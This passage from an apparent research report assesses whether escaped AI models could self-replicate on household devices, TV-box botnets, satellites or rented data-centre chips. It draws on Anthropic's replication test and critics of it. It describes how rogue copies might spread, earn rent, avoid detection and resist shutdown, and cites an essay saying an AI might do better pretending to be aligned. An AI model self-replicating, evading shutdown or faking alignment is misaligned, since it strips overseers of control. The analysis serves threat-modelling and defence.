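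### What fits on each kind of device

At 4 bits per parameter, each gigabyte of spare memory holds nearly 2 billion parameters. Spare memory is what is left after the operating system, the program that runs the model and the text the model is working on. The rough comparison below is based on this, and its figures for the number of devices in use are only orders of magnitude.

| Device | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Typical writing speed | Number in use |
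|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC | 8 to 32 GB on the graphics card | 9B to 40B | tens of tokens a second or more | over 100 million |
| Other PC or laptop | 8 to 32 GB | 2B to 45B | 5 to 10 tokens a second for a suitable model | over a billion |
| Phone | 6 to 16 GB | 3B to 13B | 5 to 10 tokens a second for a 4B model | several billion |
| Android TV box | 1 to 4 GB | up to 3B | about 10 tokens a second for a 1B model | tens of millions at least |
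| Small appliance | under 1 MB to 1 GB | under 1B, often none | too slow to be useful | billions |

Most gaming PCs are near the bottom of their range, since cards with 24 GB or more are expensive. But a PC doesn't need a gaming card to run a language model. The AI research newsletter Import AI (2025) remarked that most computers lacked a powerful enough chip, but mixture-of-experts models have since made the chip less of an obstacle. Google's Gemma 4 26B uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so even old computers can run it. AI Productivity's *Gemma 4 26B Runs at 7 Tokens/Sec on a $150 CPU-Only Desktop* describes running it on a used machine with a 2018 processor and no graphics card. Findley (2026) got about five tokens a second from the same model on a thirteen-year-old server processor.

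Memory is now the stricter requirement for a PC. The model's weights alone take about 14 GB, which rules out the many laptops with 8 GB. The $150 desktop had 32 GB.

A high-end phone can match that desktop's speed, but with a much smaller model. daily.dev's *I turned my phone into a local LLM server* reports 7 to 8 tokens a second from Gemma 4 E4B, which has roughly 4 billion effective parameters, on a handset with 16 GB. Phones are worse hosts than this speed suggests, because they run on batteries and heat up under constant load. Their operating systems also isolate apps from one another and tend to close those that work hard in the background.

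In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tested a cheaper device, a small circuit-board computer with 4 GB of memory, about as much as a good TV box. The 1B version of Google's older Gemma 3 wrote about 13 tokens a second on it, faster than Saxton could read. The 4B version needed an estimated 3.6 GB of memory, but the board had only 3 GB free.

The 1B model was fast enough but not very capable. It passed six of eight simple checks. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control and told it to refuse requests for anything else. When asked to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list, it wrote the command anyway. Saxton tested only one board on one evening, but breaking into a device and installing software on it is far harder than controlling a light correctly.

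Many small appliances can't hold a language model. A smart bulb or plug typically has less than a megabyte of memory, enough for fewer than two million parameters. Zhou and Freeman give smart ovens as an example of a possible host, and an oven with a touch screen may well contain a computer like the one in a cheap phone.

### Fifteen TV boxes

A capable model that is too large for one TV box might be split across several. Zhou and Freeman, who test models for dangerous abilities at Anthropic, bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box had 4 GB of memory and ran a small piece of Gemma 4 26B. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.

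These were real boxes of the kind that botnets already infect. But the researchers set them up by hand, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The experiment therefore shows that the hardware can run the model, but not whether a model could take over the boxes and arrange itself across them.

At 0.39 tokens a second, generating 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and a day's output is about 34,000 tokens, or roughly fifty pages of text. An agent that writes 300 tokens in each of 200 turns would spend 43 hours writing. The same model on the $150 desktop would take less than two and a half hours.

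The boxes cost $825 in total, so the desktop is about 18 times as fast for less than a fifth of the price. TV boxes would be a poor choice for anyone who had to buy the hardware. They matter only because people already own so many that are poorly protected.

All 15 boxes were on the same local network, which is faster than the internet, and each token took about 2.6 seconds. If the boxes had been in different homes, with a delay of 50 milliseconds per link, each token would have taken about 3.3 seconds (0.3 tokens a second). Most of the delay therefore comes from the boxes themselves, and faster home broadband would help little.

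Processing input also takes time. Saxton's board processed about 37 input tokens a second with its 1B model, so a 10,000-token page of instructions would take about four and a half minutes. A model with more active parameters would take longer on similar hardware.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

Household devices vary widely, and software that works on one often fails on another. Conventional malware works only on the types of device its author prepared for. Zhou and Freeman tested whether a small model could work out the installation on its own, and a 9B model got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

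The result is impressive for a model that size, though not all nine types were household devices. 华尔街见闻 lists a small Nvidia circuit board, a Mac and a PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, was installing another open-weight model, the 8B version of Meta's Llama 3.1, rather than a copy of itself. The two are close in size, so installing a copy of itself would probably have been about as hard.

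Getting a model running once on a type of hardware is easier than doing it reliably. Nolan reports that the first generation of small models succeeded at the installation task 45% of the time. When each generation left notes for the next, later ones succeeded up to 84% of the time. Their weights didn't change, so the improvement came from reading about earlier mistakes.

The researchers also let the 9B model consult a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, but 华尔街见闻 reports that this made no useful difference because the small model couldn't produce the right questions. A worm made of small models might therefore get better at handling devices it encounters often but stay stuck on problems that none of its copies could diagnose.

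### The replication test

Zhou and Freeman tested spreading from device to device on eight cloud computers that emulated Android devices, not on actual TV boxes. The computers were behind a firewall. They put a worm on one machine and tasked it with reaching the others and setting up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2 completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and seven in the other. With only five trials, its true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

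GLM-5.2 installed the 8B Llama model on each machine rather than copying itself. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) point out that the controlling model, GLM-5.2, ran elsewhere. It would have had to, since it needs roughly 400 GB of memory at 4 bits. If each TV box held as much of GLM-5.2 as it held of Gemma, the model would need more than 400 boxes.

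So the test ended with several small models directed by a large one, GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman found that smaller models could do individual steps but couldn't combine them, which suggests that the installed copies would have stopped spreading without GLM-5.2.

Saxton notes that the targets also accepted connections without any login, which is why Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), likewise says that the researchers had removed some security steps. On real networks, the same model would do no better and probably much worse. Kimwolf's two million infected devices show that badly protected boxes are common, but the trials don't show how many of them a worm could reach.

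Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticized the study on these grounds. He wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. Besides the missing logins, he objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the researchers had told them to spread.

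Those last two points make it less likely that a model would start doing this unprompted. They matter less to whether it could, since a person could start a worm and give it the same instruction. The missing logins are a better objection, and GLM-5.2's size is perhaps the best one. The two sides disagree less about the evidence than it appears from their argument. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and the disagreement is mainly about how soon to expect one.

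### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon afterwards. To estimate the date, they measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved and assumed that the rate would continue.

Models that can already do most of the steps separately might soon manage the whole job, because a fairly small improvement at each step could be enough. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time finishes all ten only 35% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

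Other estimates put the date later. Osman forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months, which would be the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Epoch AI's estimates imply a date in between. They put models that run on a gaming card 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and the best open-weight models about four months behind. If GLM-5.2 was a typical leading open-weight model, one that runs on a gaming card should match it two to eight months after its release, which would be June 2027 at the latest.

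These estimates are for general ability, and a small model could match GLM-5.2 at installing software well before matching it at everything else. Anthropic's date is therefore possible, but at the early end of the range.

As of early December, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with a newer small model, such as the 27B Qwen 3.8, so the forecast remains unconfirmed with less than a month to go. The closest evidence comes from Palisade's older tests, in which Qwen3.6-27B could complete the whole sequence, but the targets were easy and had data-centre GPUs, which made the test less demanding than one on household hardware.

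It also matters which small model catches up with GLM-5.2. The 27B Qwen models use nearly seven times as many parameters for each token as Gemma 4 26B. If the boxes' speed depends mainly on how fast they can read the weights, a 27B Qwen model would generate only about 5,000 tokens a day on them, which could be too slow to do much even if the model matched GLM-5.2's ability.

### How fast would it spread?

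Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives their estimate as a day or more per copy.

Moving the weights would take only part of that time, about three hours on a slow home line. The agent's reading and writing would probably take longer. To finish within a day at the speed of the TV boxes, a copy could write at most 34,000 tokens while finding new devices, installing itself and correcting its mistakes.

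Even so, steady doubling would quickly produce many copies. A botnet the size of Kimwolf, divided into groups of 15 devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26B model. Growing from one copy to that number would take about 17 doublings, which is about two and a half weeks at one doubling a day or seven weeks at one every three days.

Those figures assume that the worm keeps finding vulnerable devices at the same rate and that few copies disappear. Both assumptions are generous, because the devices easiest to infect would run out first and copies split across 15 boxes would often break down. If copies typically failed before making another, the worm would die out without anyone intervening.

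### Would it be hard to stop?

Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Police can often seize the servers that control a botnet, but if every group of devices carried its own copy of the weights and harness, the replicator could spread again from any group that survived.

Owners might not notice a model running on their devices. Saxton's board kept controlling the lights while it ran the language model, and its temperature rose by only 14 degrees. Someone with an infected TV box might see only a slow menu, and few people would know how to remove the model even if they suspected a problem.

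But the argument applies only when the weights are on the devices. In Anthropic's own replication test, GLM-5.2 was a central point, so switching it off would presumably have stopped the spread, whatever was running on the eight machines.

*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. Criminals have already built botnets without central servers, including Mozi, which passed instructions directly between infected routers and video recorders. Kimwolf spread without a language model, and for most of what criminals do with such devices, adding one would be an expensive complication.

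Carrying a 26B model would also make a worm thousands of times as large as conventional malware for small devices, which usually takes up a few megabytes at most. Stanciuc reports that this gives defenders an advantage, because internet providers could detect large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate.

Such a botnet would have little computing power for its size. Stanciuc reports Anthropic's estimate that a network as large as Kimwolf would be equivalent to about 40 H100s, which anyone could rent for $118 an hour at November's prices. 华尔街见闻 puts the botnet's combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, but 133,000 copies producing 0.39 tokens a second each come to about 52,000. An AI with no money might still value free computing, but one that could earn or steal a few thousand dollars a day would do better in a data centre.

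A language model adds the ability to deal with unfamiliar devices and learn from failed attempts. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, also reports that a small agent may spend effort on devices that human attackers wouldn't bother with. That could make a wider range of household electronics worth infecting, even if each device contributed very little.

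Zhou and Freeman describe a slow "digital slime mould" living on poorly protected devices, and think that a growing number of such replicators would be a warning sign of faster ones able to break into better-defended machines. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic wants people both to secure their systems and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". The experiments support the advice to secure systems better than the advice to prepare for replicators that stay, because they tested whether a worm could reach eight undefended machines while nobody tried to remove it.

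## Could it run on satellites?

In late 2026, few satellites carry chips that can run a useful language model, so an escaped model would find little suitable hardware in orbit. SpaceX plans to launch a fleet called Starmind, in which each satellite would be a small data centre, possibly with enough memory for the largest models. Nobody could unplug such a satellite by hand, but its operator could switch it off from the ground as long as the operator still controlled the systems that send it commands.

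### What has flown so far

The American start-up Starcloud launched its first satellite in November 2025 with one Nvidia H100 on board. A month later it said it had run a version of Google's Gemma in orbit and trained a tiny language model there on the works of Shakespeare. One H100 has enough memory for the 27B Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade's tests.

China has instead used many satellites, each carrying a more modest computer. The company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Chinese reports at the time said that each carried an 8B model and that together they could do 5 quadrillion operations a second. That is about as many as five H100s can do at their rated speed, or fewer H100s if the Chinese figure counts simpler operations.

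SpaceX has far more satellites than either, with over 11,000 in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. But SpaceX built nearly all of them to relay data for Starlink, its internet service. As with botnets, a large number of devices doesn't mean there is much capacity to run a language model.

### What companies plan to launch

Google's project, Suncatcher, is still at the prototype stage. Two satellites carrying Google's own AI chips are due to launch by early 2027, according to Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space*. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, November 2026) reports that Google has also booked a launch on New Glenn, a large rocket made by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin.

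Starcloud raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). The hard part will be booking launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028, according to Dina (2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Starcloud also plans to send a prototype data centre into orbit around the Moon in 2028 (Boyle 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

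SpaceX's plan is much bigger. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised it to launch up to a million Starmind satellites. A week later, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for orbit that it is designing with SpaceX. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the computer will go into the Starmind satellites. Kyber Galaxy links 72 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs and takes up a third of the space of the equivalent ground system, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026).

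The ground version of Kyber Galaxy has about 20.7 TB of GPU memory. If Kyber Galaxy has the same amount and each satellite carries one, a single satellite could hold 13 copies of Kimi K3's weights, or GPT-5.5 at its estimated size. Goedecke objects that a frontier model is too big to hide on ordinary machines. That objection would still apply to nearly everything in orbit today, but not to a Starmind satellite.

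The first satellite is due in late 2027, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. But the licence gives SpaceX until November 2033 to launch one satellite, until 2038 to launch half of them and until 2040 to launch the rest (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Newsweek notes that the licence doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million.

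SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year, but it probably won't get close. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. SpaceX says its goal would take thousands of launches a year. Canales counts about 145 a year that authorities have approved or cleared for Starship, the rocket SpaceX would use. Even 2,000 would be about 14 times that number, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application, but the launch figures don't depend on opinions of SpaceX.

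SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in NVIDIA's announcement that space will be the "most economically compelling place to put compute". But SpaceX has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite (2026).

### Power and cooling

In orbit, a 700-watt chip such as an H100 needs about 2.1 square metres of solar panel facing the Sun. Each square metre receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight above the atmosphere, and a panel that converts 25% of this into electricity produces about 340 watts per square metre.

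Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which the satellite has to get rid of. Newsweek lists "easy thermal management" among the attractions of space, and this is optimistic. Space is cold, but a vacuum is also a very good insulator. On the ground, air or water flows past a chip and carries its heat away. In orbit nothing flows past the satellite, so heat can leave only as infrared radiation from its surface. For an ideal surface, the amount is:

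heat radiated per square metre = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts

T is the temperature in kelvins. At 20°C, or 293 K, each square metre gives off about 418 watts, so the chip needs 700 ÷ 418 = 1.7 square metres of radiator. A real radiator needs more, because it isn't a perfect emitter and it absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth. But a panel that radiates from both sides needs only half the area. A hotter panel also gives off much more heat, so at 60°C the chip needs only 1 square metre.

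Twenty H100s, the minimum needed to hold Kimi K3's weights, require 41 square metres of solar panel and 34 of radiator. Seventy-two require 148 square metres of panel and 121 of radiator, and Rubin GPUs draw considerably more power than H100s. These areas are consistent with the size of the Starmind satellites, which will measure 70 to 75 metres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

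Some orbits also pass through the Earth's shadow. SpaceX's application included orbits tilted 30 degrees from the equator. A satellite in such an orbit at an altitude of 500 km circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and spends about 35 of them in the dark. To run continuously, it needs batteries and about 3.3 square metres of panel per chip instead of 2.1. SpaceX also asked for sun-synchronous orbits, some of which stay in sunlight nearly all the time.

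Nobody could hide an orbital data centre for a rogue AI to run on. Governments track objects as small as about ten centimetres across in low orbit, so they would notice a data centre as wide as an airliner's wingspan.

### Radiation, repairs and data links

Radiation in space can make a chip compute the wrong answer. A common protection is lockstep processing, in which two processors do the same work so that a mismatch reveals an error, but this takes twice the hardware (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kyber Galaxy will have extra radiation tolerance and a way to recover from such errors.

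Radiation may be a smaller problem than it sounds. When Google announced Suncatcher in 2025, it reported testing its AI chips in a proton beam. The memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to malfunction only after nearly three times the dose Google expects a shielded chip to receive in five years in orbit. A language model can also tolerate some errors. One altered parameter among billions will often make no visible difference, although an error in the program running the model could crash it.

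Repairs are a harder problem. A technician can replace a failed GPU in a data centre within hours, but one that fails on a satellite stays broken, and the copy has to run on the chips that remain. An escaped model couldn't hire someone to fix it, as it perhaps could on Earth.

How easily a model could get its weights onto a satellite depends on the data link. A satellite at 500 km that connects directly to one ground station is in range for about ten minutes at a time. At 100 megabits per second, each pass could carry 7.5 GB, so a 27B model at 4 bits would need two passes and Kimi K3 would need more than 200. Many small satellites receive data much more slowly.

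Starmind would remove this obstacle. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites that exchange data by laser with one another and with Starlink, which passes it to ground stations, so a satellite would rarely be out of contact. If the links ran at 10 gigabits per second, Kimi K3's weights would reach a satellite as quickly as they move between two data centres. Distance wouldn't slow an agent down much, because a signal takes a few thousandths of a second to travel 500 km.

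### Would a rogue model be harder to switch off?

A model could reach an orbital data centre in much the same ways as it could reach one on the ground, but renting chips there would be a poor choice. Canales reviewed four independent estimates, in which computing in orbit costs from about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. At those ratios, an H100 that rents for $2.95 an hour on Earth would cost from about $4.40 to more than $9 an hour in orbit.

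SpaceX also develops AI, since it has merged with Musk's AI company, xAI. If it ran its own models on Starmind, one of them could start an unauthorised copy there without leaving its developer's hardware.

The operator would have a good chance of noticing a large model running without permission, because the model would use a lot of power and produce a lot of heat. A satellite can supply only so much power and shed only so much heat, so engineers monitor both closely. In most cases the operator could respond as a cloud company would.

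If the model interfered with the normal connection, the operator could try radio. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in March that the satellites would rely almost entirely on lasers but have a limited radio backup that can carry commands. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) reports that the FCC approved radio links for backup and emergency command. A satellite normally has a flight computer separate from the equipment it carries, so a radio command could cut power to the GPUs whatever was running on them. This would work only if the model hadn't also got into the flight computer.

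The ground systems are probably easier to attack than the satellites. In 2022 Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of Viasat customers' modems by breaking into the network that managed them, without having to compromise the satellite. A rogue AI that took over an operator's command centre might be able to lock the staff out of the controls, but they could still go to the building and cut the power.

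The remaining option in orbit would be to isolate the satellite. SpaceX controls the satellites, the laser network and many of the ground stations, so it could stop the rest of the network from carrying that satellite's traffic. The copy could keep running on solar power without anyone paying for electricity, but it would be cut off from the network.

A copy on a satellite might stay in orbit for a long time. Air resistance usually brings down a dead satellite from 500 km within years or a few decades, but from 1,000 km it can take many centuries. Canales notes that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 km, and that SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites higher. The electronics would fail long before the satellite fell. Until they failed, an isolated copy would be harmless only as long as every other satellite and ground station blocked communication with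 it.

### Would orbital computing weaken government control?

Szondy describes Starmind as a plan to "sidestep the physical and regulatory limitations of terrestrial facilities". Some of those limitations, such as needing a town's planning permission and a connection to the local grid, have little to do with rogue AI. But the police also can't seize a satellite with a warrant, and authorities would fall back on seizing the hardware if an operator couldn't or wouldn't shut a model down.

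The satellites' operator is still on Earth, along with its staff, launch sites and ground stations. Gregory Radisic, a lawyer who teaches at Bond University in Australia, told Newsweek that under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the United States is internationally responsible for what SpaceX does in orbit. The treaty also requires governments to authorise private companies' activities in space and to keep supervising them. Governments have no obvious equivalent duty for data centres on the ground.

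Governments have plenty of legal authority over orbital computing but have used little of it on the computing itself. SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt it from launch deadlines and from posting a bond. The FCC set deadlines but did not require a bond, and it declined to carry out an environmental review. Twice a year, SpaceX must report how many satellites it has deployed, how many communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation. A satellite running a rogue AI would be counted in that report as a working satellite.

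The FCC could perhaps require future licensees to have a separate way of cutting power to the chips. It has time to consider this, because it is still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centres and few of the satellites exist yet. Radisic thinks decisions with global consequences need international coordination as well as national licensing, though he raised concerns about crowding, debris and the night sky rather than AI.

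Foreign satellites are harder to control. Chinese state media said in 2026 that the country planned an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. The American government couldn't order its operator to switch anything off, just as it couldn't with a data centre in China. The United States, China, Russia and India have all shot down satellites of their own, so a government could destroy one as a last resort. But the debris would endanger other satellites, and the attack wouldn't affect copies of the model running elsewhere.

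## How many copies could the available hardware support?

The AI chips running in data centres at the end of 2025 had enough memory for about 16 million copies of a 27B model, or a million copies of a model with 1 TB of weights. An escaped model would probably get only a tiny share of them, but a thousandth of the chips would still hold 16,000 small copies or 1,000 large ones. The cost of renting chips and the attention a large operation attracts would probably limit the number of copies long before the supply of chips did.

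### The world's stock of AI chips

Chips differ in speed, so researchers often count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because installation takes time, Epoch estimates the number running at 12 to 16 million. These figures are uncertain because chip companies rarely disclose exact sales. They also cover only specialised AI chips, so they leave out the gaming cards in people's homes.

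The stock roughly tripled in 2025. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI describes it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year and the capacity to run agents 4.6 times. If the whole stock also grew 2.6 times in 2026, the total sold is now around 50 million. The calculations below use 16 million, the upper estimate of what was running at the end of 2025, so they probably understate today's supply.

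A few companies own most of these chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, while Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China.

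The owners rent much of this hardware to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These add up to about 6 million, which leaves about 10 million for all other uses, from advertising systems to single servers rented by small companies.

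### Dividing the stock into copies

An H100-equivalent is a measure of speed, but the number of copies depends on memory. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 13.4 TB for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips and 20.7 TB for a rack of the newer GB300s, or about 74 and 114 GB per H100-equivalent. Assuming 80 GB per H100-equivalent is therefore close enough for a rough estimate.

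A 27B model fits on one H100 even at 16 bits per parameter. A 1 TB model needs at least 13, and in practice 16, since H100 servers usually come with eight. The number of copies is then:

copies = share of the stock × 16 million ÷ chips per copy

| Share of running chips | H100-equivalents | Copies of a 27B model | Copies of a 1 TB model | Rent per day at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 160 | 160 | 10 | $11,300 |
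| 0.01% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 100 | $113,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1% | 160,000 | 160,000 | 10,000 | $11.3 million |

If only 12 million chips were running, the same shares of them would support a quarter fewer copies and cost a quarter less. Even 16,000 chips are less than 1% of the number OpenAI was using.

### A copy is not a worker

The table counts sets of weights, and one set can run many agents at once. The number of agents depends heavily on how much text each one has to read. Epoch modelled all of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the total supply, running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to a long programming session, they could produce only 500 million.

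Epoch AI assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, a thousandth of those chips could run about 570,000 sessions with short inputs or 14,000 with long ones. The same chips could hold only about 1,600 copies of Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up 500 GB. Counting copies would therefore understate the number of agents by a factor of about nine with long inputs and more than 300 with short ones.

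On weak hardware, by contrast, counting copies overstates how much work they can do. The 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment together hold a complete copy of a model, but they would generate only 34,000 tokens a day. One H100 running a 27B model at 16 bits can generate up to five million a day in a single session. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to roughly a million output tokens per employee per day, about 30 times what the boxes would generate. Adding more groups of boxes wouldn't finish a single long job any sooner if each step depended on the one before.

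Reliability matters as much as speed. The same 16,000 chips can hold 16,000 copies of the 27B model or 1,000 of the 1 TB model. Suppose every copy attempts one job a day, and the small model succeeds 5% of the time and the large one 80%. Both groups then finish 800 jobs a day, but the small copies fail 15,200 times and the large ones 200 times. If the job is breaking into a server or opening an account, somebody may notice those failures. Extra copies of the small model don't help if it can't do the job at all.

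### Paying the rent

At November's prices, running a copy of the 27B model on a rented H100 costs $71 a day. Running a 1 TB model on 16 rented H100s costs $1,133 a day.

Epoch calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, or $12 per million. If the larger copy sold its output directly at that price, it would have to sell 94 million tokens a day to cover its rent. That is about 1,100 tokens per second, or 31 customers each receiving 35 tokens per second around the clock.

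Selling finished work to clients could pay better. Apple reportedly lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. A quarter of that allowance would pay for the 27B copy, and four allowances would pay for the 1 TB copy. A competent agent could plausibly earn this much if it can find clients.

An escaped model renting chips as a small customer may not pay much more per chip than a large AI company. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. GPU prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a similar bulk deal might now cost $2.60, compared with $2.95 for a small customer. Unused capacity is a bigger handicap than price. By Epoch's formula, an ideal GB200 rack with ten users produces less than 2% as much text as one kept fully busy by about 870 users, for the same rent.

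A copy that earned more than its rent could save up for another one. If it earns e dollars a day, pays r dollars in rent and needs d days' rent in hand before starting a new copy, and if all the copies do the same, then:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × d × r ÷ (e − r)

If each new copy of the 27B model starts with a month's rent in hand, the number of copies doubles in three weeks when each earns $142 a day, in seven weeks at $100 and in a year at $75. Below $71 a day, the copies can't pay for themselves, and their number shrinks as their money runs out. The formula also assumes that the thousandth copy earns as much as the first, but in a small market, copies offering the same service would undercut one another.

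Stolen computing would remove the rent from this sum, but the copies would then last only as long as the theft went unnoticed.

### Getting noticed

A larger operation gives people more chances to notice it. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance per month of causing an investigation, perhaps through a disputed payment or a complaint from a victim. With ten copies, the chance of at least one investigation in a month is 1%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 16,000 there would be about 16 investigations every month. Each investigation might shut down only one copy, but a careful investigator would look for others like it.

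Putting everything in one place would be conspicuous in other ways. At full power, 16,000 H100s draw about 11 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre typically draws around twice as much power as its chips, which brings the total to roughly what 18,000 American homes use. Renting that many chips would also cost more than $400 million a year, and suppliers usually know who their customers of that size are.

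### Why growth would level off

If the number of copies doubles every T days, one copy becomes 2^(t/T) copies after t days. A doubling time of 30 days gives eight copies after 90 days, and one of 10 days gives 512. With a doubling time of three days, the formula gives more than a billion, about 67 times the number of H100-equivalents that were running at the end of 2025. Small differences in the growth rate therefore matter far more than the number of copies at the start, since starting with a thousand times as many copies is equivalent to only about ten doublings.

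The last figure is impossible, of course. Suitable machines run out, so copies increasingly waste their attempts on machines that are already taken or can't host them, and defenders remove some of the copies. A standard equation from population biology includes both effects:

change in copies per day = g × N × (1 − N/K) − h × N

N is the number of copies, K is the number of machines they could use, g is the number of new copies each copy makes per day when machines are plentiful, and h is the fraction of copies that defenders remove each day. Growth stops when N reaches K × (1 − h/g).

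Suppose there are 1,000 usable machines and the number of copies would double every three days if nobody intervened, which makes g about 0.23. If each copy lasts ten days on average, h is 0.1 and the number of copies levels off at about 570. If each lasts less than about four days on average, h is greater than g and the population dies out, even if nobody finds every copy at once.

Neither K nor h would stay constant in practice. K falls as owners patch their machines and rises as companies install new ones. The removal rate should rise once defenders know what to look for, so a fast start doesn't guarantee a large population later.

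### Hard to eliminate, or unable to compete?

People who think rogue agents would be hard to eliminate expect that agents about as capable as a skilled person could keep some copies running even if governments and companies made a concerted effort to stop them. They don't expect the agents to control 5% of the world's GPUs or to rival a large company. Suitable chips have many owners in many countries, and some countries would enforce controls less strictly than others. If the copies worked in dozens or hundreds of independent groups, shutting down most of the groups wouldn't stop the rest. Insurgencies and hacker networks have survived expensive campaigns against them for similar reasons.

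Sceptics answer that legitimate users would outcompete such agents. Running Kimi K3 on one's own hardware is hard and expensive, and a rogue AI would bid for chips against companies and governments with more money and better models. Its success would depend on how capable it was compared with its competitors. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could have become rich, but a business built on GPT-3 today would lose its customers to rivals using current models.

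*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that these aims conflict. Large training runs and chip holdings are visible, but an AI that stays small and quiet falls behind. The essay compares such an AI to a start-up that must also hide its owner and goals, and suggests that an AI would probably do better by staying inside a company and pretending to be aligned. One reader objected that companies already carry out big training runs in secret. The reply was that data centre operators presumably know who their customers are, but this holds only if the customers' stated identities are real.

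An escaped model could avoid training by installing a newer open-weight model, much as Claude installed Qwen in Palisade's tests. That would keep its abilities fairly current, but the newer model might not share its aims or might refuse to help.

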